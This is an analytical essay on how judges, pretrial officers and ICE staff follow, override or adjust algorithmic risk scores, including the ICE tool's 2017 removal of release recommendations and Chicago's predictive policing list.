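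Judges paid attention to risk scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for diversion, who were otherwise much alike. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges also gave longer sentences to people with high scores, so total incarceration stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

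One reason was that judges were lenient towards young offenders despite their high scores. Age is among the best predictors of reoffending, so a 20-year-old tends to get a high score, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who spares a 20-year-old may accept the prediction but want the sentence to reflect the offender's lesser blame.

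The results on race are harder to explain in this way. In the courts where scores had the most influence, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Case details that the score leaves out might account for some of that difference in leniency, but no accepted sentencing aim would justify it. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants.

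The clearest hint that judges use risk scores as political cover comes from a separate score for sex offenders. Virginia designed it only to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, yet on average sentences became shorter and fewer sex offenders went to prison. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may therefore have let them impose a shorter sentence with less fear of blame. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack ads in the 1980s.

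The scores may instead have persuaded judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac find this explanation less satisfying because the tool only ranked offenders and gave no reoffending rates. But a ranking can still change a judge's mind about a particular person. Stevenson and Doleac also ran only a limited analysis because there were few cases.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

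A judge may know something important that the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested how often such knowledge improves decisions, using 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Recommendations to release were about five times as common, so overrides to detain still slightly outnumbered overrides to release.

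Judges can override an algorithm's recommendation because they disagree about who is risky or because they want to release more or fewer people overall. Angelova and colleagues isolated the first reason by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare that judge's results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants the same way will do exactly as well as it does, while one who ranks them better will see fewer missed court dates and new arrests.

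Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the court's assignment of cases, which was close to random among judges working the same shifts. When a judge released nearly everyone below a given score, the behavior of those released showed roughly how all such defendants would behave. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate behavior at a release rate of 100%.

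An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random. Overall, judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The better judges overrode risk scores about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not identify them. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These findings support the idea that some judges have useful private information, but they would be hard to use in an individual complaint, because the estimates for single judges are generally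 too imprecise to reliably identify the better ones.

After a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, less accurate judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to a memorable event. Albright points out that fear of blame could produce the same decisions, since such a case may make the public less forgiving of leniency.

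Most judges whose overrides were less accurate than the algorithm may have sincerely believed they were correcting it. In this city the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes, so lower accuracy is a fair criticism of their decisions. It would be a less fair criticism of the Virginia judges, who could lawfully consider how much blame an offender deserved.

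### Trials that withheld the score

The most direct way to measure a score's influence is to show it to judges in some cases and withhold it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, so whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) was essentially random. Cases entered the trial over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

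*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation about 75% of the time when they saw it and about 70% of the time when they did not, so the 75% figure is not evidence of strong influence on its own.

Imai and colleagues report a larger trial covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there made the initial decision from paper files, without a hearing. The table shows the share of all cases in each group in which judges went against the recommendation.

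| Decision against the recommendation | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin: release, when the PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Wisconsin: cash bail, when the PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Utah: release, when the PSA did not recommend it | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Utah: cash bail, when the PSA recommended release | 52.7% | 46.1% |

In Wisconsin, disagreements of both kinds became less common when judges saw the score. The changes almost cancelled out, so the share of defendants who received cash bail stayed at about 25%. Judges don't seem to have used the score to move everyone in the direction they already favoured. Individual judges may still have done so in opposite directions, or followed the score mainly when they had no strong opinion.

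In Utah, seeing the score made judges more lenient when the PSA recommended release. They set cash bail in about 72% of those cases, compared with about 80% for judges who had not seen it. Each group had more than 3,000 such cases, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When the PSA did not recommend release, seeing the score made almost no difference. This fits the liability theory, in which a recommendation to release protects the judge from blame. A simpler explanation also fits. Judges were already refusing release in about 85% of those other cases, so the score had less room to make them harsher.

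Neither trial shows that judges who resist the score are being unreasonable. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing Wisconsin judges the PSA recommendation did not make their decisions significantly more accurate, and that following it automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. Following it would have led to cash bail for more people who would have behaved well without it.

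This does not necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin recommendation as it stood, which was harsher than the judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant and tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. Wisconsin's problem could be where officials set the cut-off for cash bail, even if the scores rank people reasonably well.

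Judges in Utah may have noticed something useful in the files. Among defendants whom the PSA recommended releasing and whose judges had not seen the score, 9.8% of those the judge released were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Imai and colleagues caution that such raw comparisons can't show how often judges were right. Cash bail may have kept some defendants in jail, where they could not be arrested for a new crime, and losing a job while in jail may have made others more likely to offend later.

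Utah is a promising place to investigate this because the researchers obtained the files judges used, including the arresting officers' sworn statements. Those files should contain anything a judge knew about the defendant beyond the score, so researchers can look for the details that led judges to override the score and check whether those details predict new arrests.

### What judges say about the scores

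These studies record judges' decisions but contain little about how judges explain them. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Most of these hearings began with the judge declaring that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. Judges then cited the score when it was politically useful, and otherwise habitually said "despite the" score and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

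A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall said that when a victim wants a defendant locked up, judges sometimes use the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". They tell the victim that the risk assessment guides them and that their job is to set a bond based on the statute and the score.

Rubel, Castro and Pham would call this agency laundering if Hall had already chosen release and wanted the victim to think the choice was not really his. But a low score can be a good reason for releasing someone over a victim's objection, since the law requires the least restrictive conditions that will protect the public. Hall may have given his real reason in a way that also spared him an argument. It would help to know whether he had ever released a defendant with a high score in similar circumstances, and what he told the victim then.

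Judge Miller's advice was even closer to a rule for selective adherence. Miller said that judges who are going to release someone should listen to the risk assessment, because it is more accurate than their gut, but that in other cases a judge sometimes needs to "go outside the line". Taken literally, this means choosing the outcome first and then deciding how much the score should count. But Miller was speaking informally and may have meant only that serious charges need more thought.

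Other judges gave reasons unrelated to protecting themselves from criticism. Judge Brown found the score most useful when he had not had time to read the file. Judge Garcia routinely dismissed scores she considered too high, and gave the example of a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine and a long criminal history. She also dismissed scores she considered too low, because they did not account for weapons and victims.

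Several months after their interview, Esthappan watched Garcia detain a man whose lawyer had just cited his low risk score. The man faced battery charges involving a gun with an extended magazine, and Garcia said the charge outweighed the score. This is a fairly good sign that she honestly disagreed with the score, because she had stated her objection long before she saw the case, it applied to any defendant with such a weapon, and she acknowledged the low score in open court.

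Judges are selective in how much they rely on the score to explain a decision. When it agrees with them, they can cite it in place of their own reasons, and when it disagrees, they can dismiss it with a short moral judgment. Saying "despite the score" is not selective reporting, because everyone in the courtroom hears that the judge is departing from it. Judges also need little defence for a harsh override. They told Esthappan that they feared seeing their names in the newspaper after releasing someone dangerous, while nobody held them to account for detaining someone harmless.

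Esthappan concludes that judges used scores to make punitive decisions look legitimate, although Hall's example involves leniency. Both could be true if judges cite a score whenever they expect criticism. However, Esthappan relied on what judges said about themselves in interviews and did not measure whether their use of scores affected who was released. The 27 judges were 44% of those handling pretrial hearings in the four courts, a high share for this kind of research, but those willing to discuss the subject may differ from the rest.

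### Which data can separate the explanations

A judge who follows convenient scores and overrides others might be using the scores to justify decisions already made, drawing on private information, pursuing a different aim or distrusting the tool. We can't tell from a list of overrides which explanation is right, and more than one may apply to the same judge.

Private information is the easiest explanation to test, because overrides based on it should improve results. Angelova and colleagues test it well by comparing results at equal release rates, and their findings suggest that private information helps a minority of judges and misleads most of the others. If a judge has a different aim from the tool, the overrides should follow a characteristic such as youth, even when the judge has every reason to believe the prediction. To check for a different aim, researchers need to know what the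 law allows judges to consider and how judges treated the same kind of defendant before they had the tool.

Distrust of risk scores is common enough to take seriously. *Judging Risk* found that judges varied widely in how they used risk assessment in sentencing and were quite divided in their attitudes towards it. But a judge who distrusts the tool as a whole should give it little weight even when it agrees with them, and should not tell a victim that it guides the decision. A judge who distrusts only certain inputs, as Garcia did, should object to them consistently. Interviews before the decision help show whether they do, as do records of cases where the disputed input pushed the score in the direction the judge wanted.

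Using a score as cover is the hardest to establish, partly because "cover" can mean two things. In Albright's liability theory, a judge would like to release the defendant but would not dare to without the recommendation. The recommendation changes the outcome, so comparing release rates with and without it can detect the effect. In the second sense, the judge has already decided, so the score changes the explanation but not the release rate.

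Elections are one way to test the liability theory. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges tend to impose harsher sentences as re-election approaches. If recommendations protect judges from blame, a recommendation to release should make more difference to a judge who is about to face voters than to one whose job is secure. Comparing states is less informative. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges, jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included risk scores, but the reform also changed much else about bail.

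To detect judges who had already decided, researchers would need to compare their decisions with the reasons they gave. Esthappan suggests analysing courtroom transcripts, which would be most useful alongside a trial in which some judges don't see the score. In Wisconsin, a judge who cited the score whenever it agreed with the decision would have cited it in about 75% of cases. A transcript alone would make it look as though the score had influenced all of those decisions. But the comparison group suggests that the judge would have agreed with the score in about 70% of cases without seeing it, so the score made a net difference in only about one in 13 of the decisions it appeared to support. The true number could be higher if the score also pushed some judges away from its recommendation.

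## Officials who adjust the risk tool itself: Virginia pretrial officers and US immigration detention

Officials who produce a risk score can change it, while a judge who disagrees with the score can usually only set it aside. Some pretrial officers in Virginia change the information they enter about a defendant. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports people for immigration violations, has repeatedly changed its risk assessment software.

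### How Virginia officers fill in the form

For *Overriding (In)justice* (2024), Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work. Twenty-six were supervisors or data analysts in 11 states. The other 48 worked in Virginia, mostly as pretrial officers or their supervisors, and 16 of them were public defenders. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and watch bail hearings.

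All 35 pretrial agencies in Virginia use the same risk tool. An officer interviews the defendant in jail and enters risk factors, each worth a number of points. The total determines the risk level, and a chart lists whether to recommend release or detention for each combination of risk level and type of charge. The officer's report to the court contains the recommendation, the risk factors and the defendant's criminal history.

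Some of the factors depend heavily on the officer's interpretation. One officer told Riley that a defendant counts as employed if they work 20 hours a week or are the main carer for a child or relative. He didn't care whether they paid tax on their earnings, because he thought the point was whether they had structure in their week. A colleague in the same agency put the minimum at 30 hours and said that odd jobs did not count. Only the first officer would count a defendant who worked 25 hours a week for cash as employed.

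The state manual gives examples of a "history of drug abuse", such as repeated use or past treatment, but does not say how far back to look. One officer looked for convictions, counselling or failed drug tests. Another relied on conversation and pointed out that "a while" can mean two or three years to an officer and three days to an addict.

These differences can arise without any motive, but another officer described testing different answers deliberately. When a defendant was close to the line between recommending release and recommending against it, this officer would "go back and play with it and change it" to see whether different answers about work or drugs altered the result. Usually they didn't. When they did, the officer sometimes gave the defendant the benefit, "if I think it is legitimate", and sometimes did not.

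When choosing an answer, the officer already knows which recommendation each one will produce, so the officer's view about whether the defendant should go home can determine whether they record the defendant as having a job. The judge then receives a recommendation that seems to support that view independently but partly repeats it. An officer who decided what counted as a job before running the tool might make the same entry and produce an identical report. The practice still has a reasonable defence, because an answer that will decide the case deserves the most care, and the officer claims to have used only answers that seemed legitimate.

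Sometimes a defendant has no score because the interview never took place. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined their interviews, to avoid arranging them. A public defender told Riley that the court then holds the noted lack of cooperation against the defendant.

### Overrides with and without a trace

Virginia officers can also disagree with the tool openly by entering their own recommendation in the state's case management system and writing a short justification for the court. Under state guidelines, they should not override more than 15% of recommendations. But the system also lets them describe "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances without recording an override, and Riley found that these notes let officers get around the limit. For example, an officer can leave a recommendation to release in place and attach a paragraph arguing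 against it.

Officers used this freedom very differently. One believed that nobody should override the tool, because it works best when officers administer it as designed. An officer in a neighbouring jurisdiction overrode it so often that the state questioned him but never punished him.

Some overrides came from honest disagreement about what the tool should measure. One officer recommended detention for homeless daily heroin users because she feared they would die if released, a risk the tool is not designed to predict.

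Other officers wanted to protect themselves. One recommended against bond in rape cases, whatever the tool recommended, and preferred to let the judge overrule that advice so that a later crime "can't come back on pretrial". Albright attributes the same fear of blame to judges in the liability theory, but here it affects the advice that judges receive.

One agency found another way to avoid blame. After uncomfortable exchanges with prosecutors, it began printing a disclaimer on every report, stating that the software generated the recommendation and that it did not reflect anyone's professional opinion. The disclaimer is fair if officers only enter facts, but it would be misleading if an officer had tried two answers and kept the one that gave the preferred result.

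Riley proposes four attributes for comparing such behaviour:

- **Formality** is the extent to which rules, policies or conventions govern it.
- **Traceability** is whether it leaves a record, and whether the record identifies the officer.
- **Observability** is who can see it, such as the judge or the public.
- **Enforceability** is whether it breaks an explicit rule.

The three methods that Virginia officers described differ on all four.

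| | Formal override | Written note | Changed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Official procedure | Official field, free text | None |
| Traceability | Recorded, with reasons | Recorded | At most the final answer |
| Observability | Judge and lawyers | Judge and lawyers | Only the officer |
| Enforceability | 15% limit | Outside the limit | Weak, because definitions are vague |

The state limits the most visible method. A stricter limit could make the reports less informative, because officers who still disagreed with the tool would have more reason to adjust their entries. Riley did not measure how often officers do this, but it may be rare, since only one of the officers quoted described trying different answers.

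Centralising the work removes some of the opportunities for officers to adjust scores. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres and uses a tool that needs no interview. But the state's supreme court also directs officers to write investigative reports on defendants, which give them room to argue for release or detention. A participant told Riley that the head of pretrial services in another jurisdiction brought cake to the judges' meetings and found a way to add her supervisors' narratives to the case files. The participant said those narratives were "not based in science".

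### A tool meant to reduce detention

ICE decides within 48 hours of an arrest whether to hold someone while their immigration case proceeds. The law requires detention for some groups, such as people with certain convictions. ICE can detain other people, set a bond of at least $1,500 or release them on conditions. In choosing, it has to consider each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding.

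Since January 2013, ICE staff across the country have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help them decide whether to detain or release people. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, explain that the program combines database records with interview answers. It rates the person's danger and flight risk as low, medium or high, and uses these ratings to recommend release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. An officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor then makes the final decision.

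Officials in the Obama administration hoped that the tool would lead ICE to detain fewer low-risk people, but the tool had little power to do so. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) found that training materials instructed supervisors to override recommendations that conflicted with local detention policy.

Evans and Koulish needed years of requests and a federal lawsuit to find out how the tool calculated risk. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, at first replied that it had no relevant records. The researchers eventually obtained the scoring rules, but no documents showing why ICE had chosen those risk factors or how it had validated their weights.

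### Edits that followed the overrides

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of its risk tool. Staff have to record any disagreement with the tool, so the researchers could compare how often officers dissented from low and high risk ratings. They treated more frequent dissent from low ratings as a sign that officers favoured detention.

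Under version 2.3, which ICE used around the 2012 election, officers dissented in 32.6% of cases with a low rating for danger and 17.8% of cases with a high one. Under version 6.3, which it used before the 2016 election, the figures were 20.3% and 1.7%. Dissent had fallen overall, but the gap had grown from about 15 percentage points to 19. (A chart in the same paper gives gaps of 12 and 16 points, apparently because two of the numbers changed places.)

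Officers may dissent more from low ratings partly because those cases differ in other ways. To allow for this, Koulish and Calvo used a standard method called an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap in two:

$$\bar{y}_L - \bar{y}_H = (\bar{x}_L - \bar{x}_H)\,\beta_H + \bar{x}_L\,(\beta_L - \beta_H)$$

Here *y* is the rate of dissent, *x* is the measured features of the cases, and *β* is how strongly dissent responds to those features. The subscripts *L* and *H* mark low and high ratings. The first part of the sum is the gap we would expect from differences between the cases. The second part, which Koulish and Calvo call punitive bias, comes from officers responding differently to similar features. It accounted for 4.7 points of the gap under version 2.3 and 9.9 points under version 6.3.

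"Punitive bias" is a strong name for what is left over after a calculation like this. The measured features included the flight-risk rating, the office's caseload and the time until the election, but not the details of the person's criminal record, so an officer who rejected a low rating because of those details would add to the "bias".

The timing of dissent is more suggestive, because the contents of a file don't depend on the news. On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Dissent in low-risk cases averaged 26% over about six weeks around that date, but reached 43.5% the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. However, those figures cover only two days, and the researchers' regression for the same six weeks gives an average of 7.4%, which is hard to reconcile with 26%.

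The evidence that dissent led ICE to edit the tool comes mainly from a memo that headquarters sent to field offices in January 2014; none of these calculations shows it. In the memo, headquarters announced changes that would align the tool with ICE's priorities and with "actual Detain/Release decisions", and that were intended to reduce overrides by supervisors. One change put more weight on criminal records, so that fewer people received a low rating. Koulish and Evans add that ICE judged how well the tool worked by how often staff overrode it.

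A developer could defend this on the grounds that experienced supervisors who keep rejecting a recommendation may know something the tool leaves out. But to find out who was right, ICE would have needed to check whether the people it released came to court and stayed out of trouble. If agreement is the measure of success, any edit that makes the tool repeat its users' habits will look like an improvement, even though the tool was supposed to be a check on those habits.

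Other edits followed changes in policy. In February 2015, after President Obama announced new enforcement priorities, ICE dropped most of the evidence about flight risk, such as family ties and a stable address. The new scoring depended largely on how recently someone had entered the country or received a removal order. ICE also removed the option to recommend bond. Evans and Koulish object that enforcement priorities are not evidence of risk, so the high ratings supervisors saw reflected policy rather than risk. The same revision was more lenient about most traffic offences, including driving without a licence, which no longer counted towards a person's danger rating.

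### The removal of "release"

In February 2017, soon after Trump took office, Homeland Security Secretary John Kelly told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. On 5 June, ICE changed its risk tool so that it could no longer recommend release, only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also cut the number of referrals by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

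Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect using regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions just before a date with decisions just after it. Most other influences, such as the mix of people ICE arrests, tend to change gradually, so a sudden change on the day of the edit is probably due to the edit. Hausman found that the share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

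This method measures the combined effect of everything that changed that day, so Hausman could not separate the loss of the release option from changes to the flight-risk scores. If managers also told officers to detain more people that day, the estimate would include the effect of that instruction.

Before the edit, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people but almost none of its recommendations to detain them. By contrast, judges in Stevenson and Doleac's Virginia sentencing study, which Hausman cites, overrode 57% of recommendations to divert offenders from prison or jail and 27% of recommendations against diversion. Hausman knows of no other setting where officials almost never reject a recommendation to detain, and suggests that ICE officers may lack the independence to reject one because they answer to supervisors.

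The pattern looks like selective adherence. It can't be simple automation bias, because officers readily rejected advice to release people. But the data don't show whether they were following their own preferences or their managers'.

Removing the tool's recommendations to release had a large effect, even though officers already rejected most of them, because it mattered most for officers who would have followed one. Before June 2017, such an officer could release someone by agreeing with the tool. Afterwards, the officer had to record a disagreement to release someone, unless the tool referred the case to a supervisor. Officers recorded such disagreements only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

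### Low-risk detainees in New York

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued ICE for records of its detention decisions in New York City. The *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020) analyses those records for a later lawsuit against the agency. Hausman was working for ICE's opponents, but the figures came from ICE. The table covers people the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk.

| Year | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | Tool referred to supervisor | ICE detained without bond |
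|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 0 | 66 (44%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 1 | 116 (35%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 1 | 94 (76%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 0 | 66 (58%) |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 72 | 208 (85%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 144 | 158 (97%) |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 62 | 67 (96%) |

In 2013, New York staff were more lenient than the tool. It recommended release for 56 low-risk people, but ICE released or offered bond to 85, so staff must have overridden at least 29 recommendations to detain. Officers later became very reluctant to do this, so the cause of their reluctance was not a permanent part of the job.

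By early 2017, staff had become much harsher than the tool's recommendations. The tool made all 148 of that year's release recommendations before ICE edited it in June. In that period, the office handled 155 low-risk people and detained 123 of them without bond, so staff overrode at least 116 of the recommendations. The detention rate for low-risk people had therefore already risen from 58% in 2016 to 79% before the edit, and it rose to 96% afterward.

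Hausman's declaration attributes the change in decisions to the change in recommendations. But much of the change in decisions came before the recommendations changed, both for low-risk people in New York and for all the office's cases together. The office detained 60% of people without bond in 2014 and 92% in 2015, the year ICE removed the bond option and rewrote the flight-risk factors. The number of cases also halved that year, so the office may have been dealing with a different group of people.

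Koulish and Evans describe a similar rise in overrides in early 2017. For people rated low for danger, whatever their flight risk, supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations in February and almost 40% in May. Koulish and Evans conclude that officers "trained" the algorithm by disagreeing with it until ICE changed it. That may be right, but Kelly's instructions could also explain both the overrides and the change.

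After the edit, the tool rarely recommended detention for low-risk New Yorkers. In 2018 it referred 144 of 163 cases to a supervisor, and ICE detained all but five of the 163. Supervisors therefore chose detention in at least 139 cases where the tool had left the decision to them, so staff following the tool's recommendations can't explain those detentions.

In 2020, The Intercept mistakenly reported that the algorithm had recommended detention without bond for 53% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 97% afterwards. Those percentages were for ICE's final decisions. Before the June 2017 edit, the tool had recommended release for 69% of low-risk people.

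The edit did change what the records showed. In early 2017, a supervisor who detained a low-risk person usually had to override a recommendation to release them. A year later, the same decision no longer went against a recommendation, so it didn't count as an override. Anyone who judged the tool by its override rate would have thought it was working better.

### The lawsuit and ICE's reply

The NYCLU and a public defender organisation, the Bronx Defenders, filed the later lawsuit in February 2020. They alleged that ICE's New York office had secretly stopped releasing people in mid-2017 and no longer considered each case individually. ICE replied that it had no such policy. Its lawyers argued that "an ICE supervisory officer makes the final discretionary determination" after using the tool.

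William Joyce, the office's deputy director, gave innocent reasons for the high detention rate. He said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a criminal conviction or pending charges, and that more people were missing their hearings after ICE released them. One of the two named plaintiffs, Jose Velesaca, had two convictions for drink-driving, and an immigration judge had also refused him bond.

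These points could explain why ICE detained most people. They do much less to explain why it detained nearly everyone its own tool rated low on both risks, or why it had not done so a few years earlier. The plaintiffs also said that immigration judges granted bond to about 40% of the people ICE had detained, once they got a hearing. The judges may have heard evidence that officers did not have, but the figure makes it hard to believe that almost nobody deserved release.

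Judge Hellerstein's *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) found a "clear and substantial likelihood" that the plaintiffs could prove the policy existed. The government had not argued that such a policy would be lawful. Hellerstein ordered the New York office not to apply stricter practices than those it used before 6 June 2017. This standard was lenient for ICE, given how many low-risk people the office had detained in the five months before that date.

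The order did not make ICE restore the old software. In a December 2020 brief, the NYCLU (2020) reported that ICE was still using the 2017 version and that an ICE witness could not identify any substantive practice the agency had changed to comply. ICE had created a form, sent one guidance email and held two short training sessions.

The two sides settled in 2022. ICE agreed to consider release in every case the settlement covered, document each assessment and send regular reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers. It still denied ever having a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

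In March 2025, the lawyers went back to court and said that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8% (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported*, 2025). Joe Biden was president for most of that period, so the practice did not depend on Trump being in office. A judge later ordered ICE to comply with the settlement and to agree a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. The judge also extended the monitoring by a day for each day that ICE fails to comply (Bronx Defenders, *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*).

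The Bronx Defenders' account does not mention whether officers still use the risk tool, and the tool's status in 2026 is unclear. Its recommendations could hardly have made much difference in New York at a detention rate of 99.8%.

An NYCLU lawyer told The Intercept that the tool's main function seemed to be providing "a veneer of objectivity and fairness". This resembles agency laundering, but it is hard to tell who the audience was. ICE did not show detainees their ratings or the tool's recommendation. It gave them a form saying only that it had decided to detain them. In court, ICE defended its decisions by pointing to the supervisors rather than the software. ICE's own staff were the most likely to take the ratings at face value, because they saw a risk assessment on the screen and might not have known how much of it was set by policy.

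### Hidden entries and hidden settings

A Virginia officer who changes an answer affects one defendant and may leave no trace. The ICE edit affected everyone who went through the system after 5 June 2017 and left a sudden break in the data, so Hausman could measure its effect without knowing what any individual officer was thinking. The data were hard to get because ICE, which had made the change, also held the records.

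Changed answers might still be detectable across a large number of cases. If officers often adjust answers to get someone under the cut-off for release, unusually many scores should fall just below it and unusually few just above. But the officer who described doing this used judgment in both directions, and adjustments towards release could cancel out those towards detention. A log of every answer an officer tried would be better evidence.

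This also matters for the studies of judges that compare people on either side of a cut-off. If officers choose who ends up on each side, the apparent effect of a recommendation may partly come from whatever the officer noticed about the defendant.

Accurate reporting by the officer would help in Virginia, where the judge needs to know which answers the officer considered and why. It would not have helped much at ICE, where an officer could enter every fact correctly and pass on the recommendation unchanged, and the result would still reflect a decision that headquarters had made before the arrest. To discover that, a detainee's lawyer would need to know which recommendations the software could give.

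## Predictive policing: what the records show about how lists and maps were used

Judges and immigration officers use a risk score to decide a particular case, so researchers can compare the score with the decision. Predictive policing seldom leaves records that can be compared this way. Software lists people for police to watch or maps places for them to patrol. If an officer later stops a driver in one of those places for a broken tail light, the officer will record the tail light as the reason. Usually nobody records whether the officer went to that street because of a prediction, would have gone there anyway, or never looked at the map.

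### How past police work feeds the predictions

Some systems rank people by their risk of committing or suffering violence. The EU has since banned some predictions about individuals. Other systems mark places on a map. PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles used, drew on ten years of data on the type, place and time of crimes to forecast where crime would occur over the next 12 hours, and marked those places with small boxes. Officers were meant to patrol the boxes visibly when they had no calls to answer.

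Both kinds of system learn from earlier police records, which depend partly on where officers were. If a system counts police stops towards a person's score, and a high score leads to more stops, the score can keep rising even if the person does nothing new. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who began fieldwork with the Los Angeles police in 2013, describes this loop in a book that The Intercept covered in *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021).

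The feedback loop should be weaker for crimes that victims report. Los Angeles used PredPol only for thefts of vehicles and thefts from them, which police mostly hear about from the owners. Even so, predictions can concentrate in certain areas because reporting or crime is uneven. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that PredPol was more likely to predict crime in poorer communities than in richer ones. This finding does not show what officers did with the predictions.

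### Chicago's list of 426 people

In 2012, Chicago's police began using models to predict who would be involved in a shooting. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and the police called the resulting ranking the Strategic Subject List. In *Predictions put into practice*, the RAND Corporation researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the version that the department sent to its district commanders in March 2013.

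This first version predicted only who would become a homicide victim, using two numbers. The first was how many of a person's co-arrestees, the people arrested together with them, later became homicide victims. The second was how many of those co-arrestees' own co-arrestees did. The model covered five years and gave more weight to recent links. For people with many links, it estimated risks thousands of times higher than the general public's. Saunders and colleagues thought these figures reflected the shape of the fitted curve more than real danger, and the developers capped the score at "500+".

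A central police unit then reviewed the scores alongside its own intelligence and changed who appeared on the list. The plan had been to list the 20 highest scorers in each of 22 districts, plus anyone who scored 500 or more, which would have produced at least 440 names. The final list had 426 names, and they were not the 426 highest scorers. Commanders who took the list for the algorithm's output were also relying on their colleagues' judgment.

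Commanders received almost no guidance on how to use the list. Most told their officers to visit the people on it, or to make contact if they came across them. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their districts, and 69% of the presentations never mentioned the list. In the few where senior officers gave advice, one suggestion was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and find ways to detain them for longer.

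The department refused to assign people to the list at random. But the editing had left some high scorers off it, and this gave Saunders and colleagues a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave each unlisted person a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{1-p(x_i)}$$

Here *p(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the estimated probability that someone with characteristics *x<sub>i</sub>*, such as age, arrests and risk score, would be on the list. An unlisted person with a 50% chance of being listed gets a weight of 1, and one with a 1% chance gets about 0.01. The weighted group closely resembled the listed people, except that its risk scores were still lower, averaging 209 against 269. The researchers therefore also adjusted for the scores directly.

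Over the next year, listed people were no less likely than the comparison group to be victims of a shooting or homicide. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list. Homicides across Chicago fell by about four a month once the list was in use, but the decline had begun before the list existed. The researchers found similar falls when they tested hypothetical start dates in any month from October 2012 onwards.

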